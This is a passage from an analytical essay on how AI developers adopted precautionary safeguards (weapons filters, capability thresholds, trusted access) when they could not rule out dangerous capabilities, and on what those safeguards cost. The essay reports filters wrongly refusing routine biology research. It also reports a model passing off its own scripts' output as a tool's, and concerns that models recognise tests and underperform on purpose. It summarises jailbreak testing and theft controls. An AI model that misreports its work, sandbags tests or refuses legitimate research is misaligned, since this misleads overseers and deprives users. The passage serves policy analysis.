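Swine flu is the closest of these cases to AI, because scientists in 1976 had only a few pandemics to learn from and an incomplete understanding of what caused them. Neustadt and Fineberg blamed part of the failure on specialists' overconfidence in "theories spun from meager evidence". But even those scientists knew that influenza pandemics happened and could estimate roughly how often.

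Another difference is that the extra risk from an earthquake swarm fades within days or weeks, so a family can sleep outside until it passes. A dangerous AI model keeps its abilities, and unlike floods and earthquakes, attackers can look for ways around a safeguard. Wang and Rogers's criticism of preparedness that rises and falls therefore applies less to AI, but a precaution may have to last as long as the model is in use.

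An AI developer can copy the way aid agencies attach an action and a budget to each trigger. It can set the trigger at a particular test score, but it has to guess what probability of harm that score represents. California's panel, by contrast, had decades of records to draw on when it announced a 1% to 5% chance of a major earthquake.

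## What have AI developers done when they could not rule a capability out?

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections against weapons misuse that it wasn't sure the model needed. Within three months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also taken precautions against biological misuse on evidence they considered inconclusive. In each case, the company's tests no longer supported the claim that its model was safe.

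### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Opus 4, its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Every earlier model had run under level 2, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Level 3 was for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained at the release that a model also needed level 3 protections if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was far enough below that threshold.

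In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4, although it was still working out whether they were needed. It was unsure because Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks for weapons work, and because some of the outside experts who probed it for dangerous behaviour found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, had improved less and stayed at level 2.

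Anthropic had largely decided what to do before it had these results. After launching Sonnet 3.7, it decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if it hadn't yet established that they were necessary. It wanted them ready in advance and expected to improve them with use. This fits the cost-loss rule, under which a precaution with a low enough burden is worth taking after either test result. The tests still mattered for Sonnet 4, because its lower scores let Anthropic leave off the extra safeguards.

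The main safeguard is a filter that blocks dangerous exchanges as they happen. To build it, Anthropic listed prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained separate models on the examples. The filter is meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's defences across many questions. Anthropic's advisers thought an attacker would need a model's help many times over a long period, so a jailbreak that works only once would be much less useful than one that works reliably.

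Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model from theft. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model. Because the model's files are very large, copying them out at that rate would take a long time, which gives staff a chance to notice.

These protections had gaps, some deliberate. The filter covered only biological weapons at first, and Anthropic did not design it to withhold single facts that anyone could look up. Testers had already found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had remedies for them. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The previous version had excluded only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders.

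Anthropic kept the option of removing the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, which is consistent with the European Commission's view that precautions should be provisional. However, Anthropic's announcement set no date for a decision. Nine months later, the company was still running the safeguards and improving them. By then it had gathered more evidence, partly from a large laboratory trial it supported, but found the results ambiguous.

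### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and work through long tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the company treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this, and the test results were mixed.

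| Test | How ChatGPT agent did | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | No better than earlier OpenAI models | All the models, even the older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40% |
| Correcting faulty laboratory protocols | Best of the OpenAI models | Still below the median expert's 42% |
| Tacit knowledge questions | Above 63%, the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile | Below the experts' consensus score of 80% |
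| Very hard questions that require a literature search | 4 out of 10 | OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5 out of 10 |
| Using a protein design tool | Could not run it, and passed off its own scripts' output as the tool's | o3 had done the same after similar failures |

Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version without refusal training. They thought it could cut days of research to minutes, especially for graduate students and others with laboratory experience. But it gave wrong details that could set a partly trained attacker back by months.

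OpenAI based its decision on the accumulation of small gains. Its earlier models had already been close to the High threshold, and although each improvement since then looked minor, enough of them could carry a model over it. A developer who compares each release only with the previous one can miss this accumulation. If ten releases in a row each improve by 10%, every comparison shows a small gain, but the last release is about 2.6 times as good as the model that preceded all ten.

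The argument applies to every model close to a threshold, though, so it can't show which release crosses it. ChatGPT agent had not improved on some tests, and OpenAI was relying less on the new scores than on how capable its earlier models already were. As with Opus 4, the probability of danger was high enough before the tests to justify a precaution with few drawbacks.

Three weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave almost word for word the same explanation for treating the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High. A developer that has applied a label like this to one model on suspicion needs a positive reason to leave it off a more capable successor, and OpenAI had not described any result that would provide one.

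### Google DeepMind's alerts

Google DeepMind takes its first precautions earlier, at an alert threshold set some way below each of the "critical capability levels" in its framework. An alert means the model may not be dangerous yet, but a version released in the next few months could be. When Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, the company sped up its work on safeguards. In August 2025, its model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reported an alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company took extra precautions while it continued to assess whether the model had reached the critical level.

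A threshold set this low will produce many false alarms, but that is acceptable when the response is mostly preparation. The 1976 proposal to stockpile swine flu vaccine had the same advantage. The drawback is that outsiders can hardly tell whether a company has sped up its work on safeguards, whereas anyone can test whether a filter is switched on.

### The zone of ambiguity and Anthropic's new policy

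Anthropic planned to add safeguards when a model crossed one of its capability thresholds, and to use the evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act as well. When it rewrote the policy containing those thresholds in February 2026, it admitted that the persuasion had mostly failed. Its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but the tests couldn't establish whether they had passed them. Anthropic had added the safeguards anyway, but it wrote that "our internal uncertainty translates into a weak external case" for action across the industry.

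Anthropic's thresholds worked as triggers for its own precautions but not as proof for anyone else. That is consistent, because a company needs better evidence to restrict others than to restrict itself.

Anthropic also said it rewrote the policy because the political climate was hostile to regulation and because a single company might be unable to meet the highest safeguard levels in the old version. It cited RAND, which considers it "currently not possible" to protect a model from the most capable states.

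Anthropic's new policy replaces some firm commitments with public goals, and the company promises to grade its own progress towards them. Every three to six months it must also publish a risk report that considers a model's abilities, the ways people might misuse it and the safeguards together. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances. This approach suits ambiguous evidence better than a rule that needs a yes-or-no answer. But it leaves more to the judgement of a company that wants to release its models, which makes the outside review very important.

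Anthropic has kept revising the policy. According to its changelog, a version from early April 2026 clarified that one threshold for AI research means a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. Later that month the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it changed the definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

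### Sabotage risk reports

The old policy also had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain what damage the model might do if it pursued goals of its own and how the company had reduced that risk.

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6 under that promise.

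This is a sensible way to handle an unclear result. Anthropic can now examine the danger without first settling whether the model has crossed the threshold, and the examination takes only staff time. But a report doesn't restrain a model, so the report's value depends on whether the company changes anything when the argument turns out to be weak.

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic now argues at length and in detail that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment. (A misaligned model pursues goals that its developers didn't intend.) It also argues that its safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if it were wrong. The weaknesses it lists include that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

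### OpenAI and the Critical level in cybersecurity

In August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level, and it took much more expensive precautions.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out Critical | Paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security rules, and monitored the model whenever it acted as an agent, including in training |
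| 28 August | The new requirements for a large training run were in place | Restarted the run |
| 1 September | Astra was at the Critical level | Planned to limit its most advanced cyber functions to a small group at first |
| 3 September | The safeguards were sufficient | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

Besides the tests, a security incident contributed to the delays. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company paused some training for two weeks after AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into an outside company's systems. The incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but the incident gave direct evidence, which no benchmark score can provide, that a model could do harm during testing.

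The evidence about Astra became stronger during August, but it was mixed. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark that tests whether models can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model's training data may have inflated this score. On one task, for instance, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw but exploited a different one it remembered. OpenAI then built a test from flaws made public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

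Experts at OpenAI also asked Astra to attack a widely used web browser without giving it any hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also broke the security of an operating system within 12 hours.

The security company Irregular got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so OpenAI still had to decide whether its own experts' results were enough. OpenAI was right to give the successes more weight, because failures don't establish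 an upper limit on a model's ability.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion. Anthropic had spent nine months on the equivalent question in biology without getting an answer. Much of the difference is because cybersecurity has more realistic tests, which a model can often finish overnight. An expensive pause is much easier to defend when the developer expects an answer within weeks.

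### Have developers relaxed any precautions?

The clearest case of a relaxed precaution is from August 2026, when Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, which can serve both medicine and weapons.

Anthropic narrowed the filter because it was stopping too many harmless requests, not because it had found the model safer than it feared. That same month it wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help. Evidence that a filter blocks harmless requests is a good reason to narrow it, because a narrower filter can interfere much less with honest users while stopping nearly as many attackers. Whether this filter still stops nearly as many depends on how many dangerous requests now get through.

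It is much harder to get the evidence that Anthropic said it would need to remove Opus 4's protections, because developers usually replace a model before anyone can finish a laboratory trial of it.

Anthropic now also varies its precautions by user. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic can therefore help vetted biologists without first deciding whether it would be dangerous to give the public the same access.

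Anthropic no longer doubts that its strongest models have passed the threshold it was unsure about in 2025. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, it judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Its doubt is now about the next threshold, which covers models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Fable 5.1 fell short of that threshold, and kept the safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

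Uncertainty about the next threshold was enough to bring in stronger safeguards in 2025, but not in 2026. One possible justification is that Anthropic had reached a judgement about Fable 5.1 but not about Opus 4. Another is that the next set of safeguards might be more burdensome, in which case the cost-loss rule requires a higher probability of danger before adding them. Outsiders can't check this second justification without at least rough estimates of the probability of danger and the burden of the safeguards.

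They can't easily check the judgement itself either. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1, noted that Anthropic relies on tests that take a lot of human work. As far as MCNAIR knew, the newest automated test for this threshold dated from May 2026.

OpenAI's language about biology has also become firmer. In November 2026, the company wrote that its GPT-6.2 models "meet" the High threshold, not only that it was treating them as High. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that scores on the tests for High had fallen slightly since the previous model. He worries that GPT-6.2 may recognise tests and deliberately underperform.

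SecureBio, an outside tester, examined the safeguards before that release and found no clear step up in the model's biological abilities. But its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version, with the separate filters turned off, rarely refused to help with evading the screening of biological orders. With the full safeguards on, the model always refused. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. A developer can fix such a weakness in days, even when nobody knows how much the model would help an attacker.

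### Critics on both sides

Some critics think developers have been too lenient with themselves. The journalist Garrison Lovely reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had broken a promise in its first policy to define its level 4 before releasing a level 3 model. Anthropic has since acknowledged that it left the later levels largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. That reasonably explains why the task was difficult, but it doesn't answer Lovely's complaint that the company dropped a commitment.

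In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the site AI Lab Watch, argued that companies seldom explain why their results show that a model is safe. A developer may conclude that a model is below the threshold even though it matches experts on several biology tests, without saying what score would have put it above. Ho and Berg of Epoch AI had a similar difficulty with Opus 4, for which Anthropic's threshold worked out to an impossible 125%. These objections are strongest when a developer uses its tests to justify leaving safeguards off. They matter less when it adds a safeguard anyway because one is easy to add, since that decision doesn't depend on the score.

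Revising a threshold weakens it if a model that would have needed safeguards under the old wording can avoid them under the new one. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most new versions, so readers can see how the text has changed. They can't always tell how the changes affect a particular model, because many of the scores are private.

Other critics think the companies exaggerate. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that would favour it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had supported exempting smaller companies from the rules. A precautionary label is also good advertising, because it suggests that the model is very capable.

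These are reasons to look for independent evidence, but they don't show that a particular filter is a bad idea. Anthropic pays for its own filter and loses some customers to it. A company trying to frighten governments into action also has little reason to announce that its public case is weak. Sacks's suspicion deserves more weight when a company uses an uncertain result to argue for rules that others would have to follow.

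GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model at OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement that the company released externally. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for admitting that the model met this level, but he doubts that the safeguards would be enough when it mattered most.

### When other developers take no precautions

A precautionary label binds only the company that applies it, though others may follow. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks like Anthropic's within months, and Anthropic says some companies have also added similar filters for biological weapons. But in 2025, four of the eight companies that Ho and Berg reviewed had not disclosed whether they ran any biology tests.

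Open-weight models pose a harder problem because anyone can download and run them. A filter runs on the developer's computers, so people with their own copy can leave it out. They can also train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests. If a later test shows that the model is dangerous, the developer can't recall the copies.

A filter on one company's model does little to stop an attacker who can switch to an equally capable model without safeguards. In the earlier illustration, one developer's safeguard removed 10% of the risk that AI adds and was worth $40 million a year. If an unprotected model of the same ability appears after six months and nearly every attacker switches to it, the safeguard is worth about $20 million in total, still four times the $5 million it costs for a year. If the unprotected model is available from the start and the safeguard removes only 1%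 of the risk, the safeguard is worth $4 million a year, $1 million less than it costs.

This is also why Anthropic's weak case for wider action matters so much. If nine of ten comparable developers add filters, a determined attacker will use the tenth developer's model. Persuading that developer to add filters too could prevent more harm than the nine existing filters combined.

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The company must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and it must keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Without such conditions, each company could use the others' weaker safeguards to justify weakening its own. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

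Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might. The copy still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had not classified as High capability. In biology, it was at most slightly better than the open-weight models already available from other developers, so releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk.

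That comparison is reasonable for a single release, but OpenAI had explained its weakness a month earlier, in its decision on ChatGPT agent. If every developer releases a model only slightly more capable than the best one already available, each release adds little risk, but together the releases can make a dangerous capability available to anyone.

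## Do cheap precautions stay cheap?

The costs of precautions can add up, just as small gains in capability do. The cost-loss rule supports acting on weak evidence only when the precaution costs little compared with the harm it prevents, so a developer needs to measure the cost as well as the danger. The best published cost figures are for filters that screen requests and answers about biological, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction.

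### What a filter costs to run

*Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025) described Anthropic's first filters of this kind. The filters added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is only about 19 extra refusals, so the true increase could have been from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

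People found the filters hard to beat too. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four got past them on all eight, and those four needed about 50 hours on average. But Anthropic warned that the filters it was deploying might be weaker than the ones in the challenge, because they were smaller, and so cheaper to run, and were meant to refuse fewer harmless requests.

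A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported a much cheaper design in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first built a classifier that judges each answer together with the request that led to it. It was harder to beat but cost 50% more to run. They then added a smaller classifier that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. In the final version, a probe does the first check. The probe is a simple calculation on internal activity the model already produces, so it adds almost nothing to the running cost. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

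| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Requests refused | Serious weaknesses per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Request and answer judged together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The final system adds only about 1% to the cost of running a model. The improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison of the systems, the first generation refused 0.073% of requests, so the drop was about a third.

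The final system's resistance to attack is also uncertain. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. If the system were no better than the first generation, they would have been expected to find three or four, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. No tester found a universal jailbreak. The cheaper system is therefore probably at least as strong as the old one, but the evidence that it is stronger is modest.

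Filters also need upkeep. In 2025, Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for each report of a universal jailbreak, and it hired other companies to watch public forums and black markets for new ones.

### How many biologists for each attacker?

A refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people send a model 10 billion harmless requests a year. The filter then wrongly refuses

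10 billion × 0.05% = 5 million requests.

If each affected person is refused five times, that is a million people. Suppose that one in ten of them is a biologist, and that 20 other people want help with a biological weapon, of whom the filter stops 18. The number of biologists it blocks for each attacker it stops is

100,000 / 18 ≈ 5,600.

Nobody knows the number of attackers, but the known cases are few. The physician Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. As with Finley's tornado forecasts, nearly all the alarms are false when the event is this rare. Stopping all 20 attackers would only lower the ratio to 5,000, whereas halving the wrong refusals would halve it.

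The filter could still be worthwhile despite this ratio, because a single attack could do enormous harm. In the earlier illustration, one developer's safeguard was worth $40 million a year. Suppose running the model costs $1 billion a year. The first generation of filters would use $237 million of computing power, far more than the safeguard was worth. The newer design would use $10 million, leaving $30 million of value, so it would be worthwhile if its 5 million wrong refusals did less than $6 of harm each on average.

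Rephrasing a homework question costs someone less than $6, but losing an afternoon's work costs a biologist far more. If one wrong refusal in 50 costs a researcher $300, those losses alone add up to the $30 million. Righetti's larger estimate of the harm made the safeguard worth $1 billion a year, which would be enough to cover the cost of even the first-generation filter.

The average also doesn't show which topics the wrong refusals affect. If biology made up 1% of harmless requests and received all the wrong refusals, the filter would block 5% of harmless biology questions.

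### Effects on researchers

The 0.05% figure is for a filter tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. When Anthropic released the more capable Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. Blocked questions went to a less capable model, so users usually got a worse answer rather than none. AI researchers soon objected, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. A narrower filter introduced in August mostly helped people with health and classroom questions. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

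LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tests how often AI systems refuse biology tasks. Experts wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. The 16 combinations of model and software refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Most refusals came from filters that blocked the request before the model started reasoning about it.

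LatchBio thinks the filters react to vocabulary. Routine tasks were full of words such as "pathogen", while the people who wrote the hazardous tasks had avoided obvious warning signs. The test therefore shows how the filters handle honest specialists and careful attackers, and they may do better against careless attackers.

Some refusals burden researchers without stopping more attackers. In *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of toxin sequences and 7% of benign ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% and 38%. The small difference on toxins could be due to chance. *RefusalBench* similarly found that Claude Opus 4.7's Peirce score (also called Youden's J) was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, with no improvement in detecting dual-use requests.

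Researchers' own accounts show that filters affect useful research, but not how common the problem is or how many months of work people lose. Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, a partner in LatchBio's benchmark, said of using the best models for bioengineering in May 2026 that "my daily experience is one of frustration". In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, an immunology PhD student complains of being limited in half of their work. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research* is by a researcher who answered the Nigerian government's call for vaccines against Lassa fever and found that safeguards restricted the work.

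The clearest evidence of how precautions burden security researchers comes from comparing two versions of one model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Claude Fable 5.1, which has the public safeguards, scored 55.8% on a coding test, while Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users, scored 60.9%. The safeguards seem to have lowered the score by about five points on a test of ordinary programming. By then, Anthropic had already made its cybersecurity filters more precise, so that they interrupted programmers about 60% less often.

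### Trusted access

Developers try to reduce these losses by loosening safeguards for professionals they have vetted. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* supports this for biology as models become more capable, provided that the developer adds other oversight when it relaxes restrictions. It also recommends that companies publish how often their models wrongly refuse requests on shared benchmarks.

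Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access for security teams in October 2026. Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, so a security team that is turned down loses a great deal. Anthropic has a separate programme for life scientists, and OpenAI has several for biology. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered one specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, only to selected business customers that worked on improving human health and had strong security controls.

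Vetting takes staff time for both the developer and the applicant. In 2025, Anthropic checked by hand whether each applicant was a legitimate organisation, followed its policies and kept information secure. Every exemption also gives attackers a new way in, because they might steal the exempt user's login details. Anthropic therefore paid other companies to look for stolen login details for sale.

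The people who fail to qualify often have the fewest alternatives. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause "high friction for some researchers", but the programme takes only selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, so a student with a personal account can't join alone. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*, the company's cybersecurity programme is open to individuals on paid plans but not to free users. In September 2026, only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so even a trustworthy vaccine laboratory in Nigeria could not have used it.

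Vetted users can also lose access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that US export controls interrupted access to an earlier model, Mythos 5, until the government approved its return. The company also keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, which may be a problem for organisations that handle confidential information.

### How the costs grow

A developer that adds a filter for biology may later want others for cybersecurity, fraud and new dangers. If five filters each used 1% more computing power and wrongly refused 0.05% of requests, together they would use 5% more and wrongly refuse 0.25%. Each filter's burden would look small when reviewed alone, so the developer should assess the combined burden of all its precautions, including those already in place.

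AI agents make small error rates matter more, because an agent may send many requests to complete one task. With one filter and 1,000 requests, the probability of at least one wrong refusal is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1,000 ≈ 39%.

With all five filters it is about 92%. These figures assume that the errors are independent. In practice the errors cluster in certain subjects, so the risk is much lower for a typical accounting task and higher for a virology task.

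Developers also seldom withdraw a precaution. Anthropic has refined its filters, but it hasn't announced that any of its models no longer needs protection against weapons misuse. An official who removes a safeguard may be blamed for a later attack, but nobody is likely to be blamed for research that the safeguard prevented.

As models improve, blocking the same subject takes away more useful work. When Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to bind to 12 targets in the body, an early step in making many drugs, nearly half of its designs worked in the laboratory. The usual rate is 10% to 15%, according to Anthropic. A block on protein design would have made little difference to biologists in 2023, when models were much weaker, but it could now slow the search for new medicines.

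Protection against stronger attackers is also much more expensive, and RAND judges that protection against the most capable states isn't yet possible. A developer that promises the next level of security because of an ambiguous test may be promising something it can't achieve, however much it spends. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic declined to interpret its own standard as requiring measures whose costs were out of proportion to their benefits.

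### Does early use make safeguards cheaper?

Supporters of early action can point out that developers learn by using safeguards. Anthropic cut the compute overhead of its filters from 23.7% to about 1% within a year of publishing the first design. It launched Fable 5 with a very broad filter, then narrowed it within weeks using new rules and training data. Anthropic thinks that waiting for a precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. For people who don't work in biology, the crude filter was much less of a burden than that delay would have been.

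This is a good argument for building a filter early, but a weaker one for imposing it on people. Cunningham and colleagues measured the final system's refusals in a month-long shadow deployment, in which the filter recorded what it would have blocked without blocking it. A developer can use the same method to learn how much computing power the filter uses and how often it wrongly refuses requests, without interrupting researchers' work. But the developer has to start blocking requests to learn how attackers respond and which mistakes users find most disruptive.

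Practice doesn't reduce every burden, either. Anthropic's improvements have mostly helped the general public, and professional biologists still have to apply for access. The fall in Opus 4.7's Peirce score shows that a newer model can be worse at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. Smaller developers may also be unable to copy the cheap design, which relies on a probe made for each model. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested freely available filters, including one that users can instruct in plain language. Making that filter stricter caught more threats but blocked even more legitimate work, so no setting gave a good balance.

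### A test for "low-cost"

A developer can check whether a precaution is really low-cost by asking four questions:

- **Money.** Does it add no more than a few per cent to the cost of running the model, including staff time and the precautions already in place?
- **Lost benefit.** Does the group it affects most lose little? An average over all users isn't enough.
- **Reversibility.** Can the developer withdraw it within days, and would that stop the losses?
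- **Burden.** Can the people who bear the cost do their work another way, or appeal?

A precaution is low-cost only if the answer to all four questions is yes. The table applies this test to a narrow filter like that of Cunningham and colleagues, to Anthropic's 30-day data retention, and to a block on all professional biology with exceptions for vetted users.

| | Narrow weapons filter | Keeping data for 30 days | Block on professional biology |
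|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About 1% more computing power, plus upkeep | Storage and monitoring | Vetting staff and lost customers |
| Lost benefit | Little for most users, perhaps more for virologists | Little, except where confidentiality rules prevent use | Large, because drug and vaccine researchers get weaker help |
| Reversibility | Days | Days, though a leak can't be undone | Days to lift, but lost research time is gone |
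| Burden | Mostly biologists, who can rephrase or use another model | Users with confidential data, who may need an exemption | Worst for students, small laboratories and researchers abroad |
| Low-cost? | Yes, if refusals in biology stay rare | Yes for most users | No |

The narrow filter could fail the test if the developer broadened it. The developer should therefore measure separately how often the filter wrongly refuses biologists, and set a limit in advance, for example 1% of harmless biology requests. If wrong refusals exceeded the limit, the developer would have to narrow the filter or justify it as a burdensome precaution.

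The block on professional biology fails the test but could still be justified, because Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger from Fable 5 than it had from Opus 4 in 2025. The same block would be far harder to justify for a model whose developer could say only that it hadn't ruled out the danger.

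## Should the decision-maker act now or wait for a better test?

A developer that hasn't ruled out a danger can gather better evidence before it imposes a burdensome safeguard. Whether it should depends on how the evidence could change its decision, how long the evidence would take to gather, and what might happen in the meantime.

### What a trial is worth

The value of information is the expected result of deciding after a test minus the expected result of deciding now. In the earlier illustration, there was a 10% chance that current models would give novices a fivefold uplift. If they did, one developer's safeguard would prevent $400 million of expected harm a year. Suppose that a laboratory trial would detect such an uplift 80% of the time and give a false alarm 5% of the time. The chance of a positive result is then

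10% × 80% + 90% × 5% = 12.5%.

The probability of the uplift is 8/12.5, or 64%, after a positive result and 2/87.5, or 2.3%, after a negative one. The table shows what a developer should do about three safeguards that each remove the same share of the risk but have different yearly costs.

| | $1 million | $50 million | $300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding now (safeguard worth $40 million) | Adopt | Leave off | Leave off |
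| After a positive result (worth $256 million) | Adopt | Adopt | Leave off |
| After a negative result (worth $9 million) | Adopt | Leave off | Leave off |
| **Value of the trial, per year** | **Nothing** | **$26 million** | **Nothing** |

The trial has a 12.5% chance of showing the developer that it should buy the $50 million safeguard to prevent $256 million of harm, a net gain of $206 million. That makes the trial worth 12.5% × $206 million, or about $26 million. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, so a similar trial would be worth far more here than it cost.

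For the $1 million filter, the trial would not be worth running even if it were free, because no result would change the decision to act. Even evidence as strong as Active Site's against a fivefold uplift, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.03, would leave the probability at 0.33%, above the filter's action threshold of 0.25%.

One trial can inform many decisions, though. A company that has decided to add a filter may not need the result, but it is useful to a competitor or a government considering a more expensive measure. This is a good reason for companies to share the cost of the trial.

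Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, suggest that European regulators start with cheap tests and require more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive or worrying. For attacks on software, the cheap test could be HonestCyberEval, which shows the model the section of code that contains a flaw. A model that fails with this much help is unlikely to manage a real attack. If the model passes, the regulator could require BountyBench, which is closer to how security experts work, or CyberGym, which covers more flaws but costs more to run.

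Mougan and colleagues would continue testing until the evaluators were confident enough in their estimate of the risk. There is a value-of-information case for stopping earlier if no plausible result of the next test would change what anyone does.

### Today's forecast or tomorrow's

The calculation so far assumes that the trial takes no time. In *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast*, Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020) extend the cost-loss rule to someone who can act on today's forecast or wait for a better one. Their example is the organiser of an outdoor event on Saturday. Cancelling on Thursday costs little, cancelling on Friday costs more, and going ahead in bad weather costs the most.

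An organiser who waits until Friday may still cancel then, or may go ahead and be unlucky. They should therefore cancel on Thursday if

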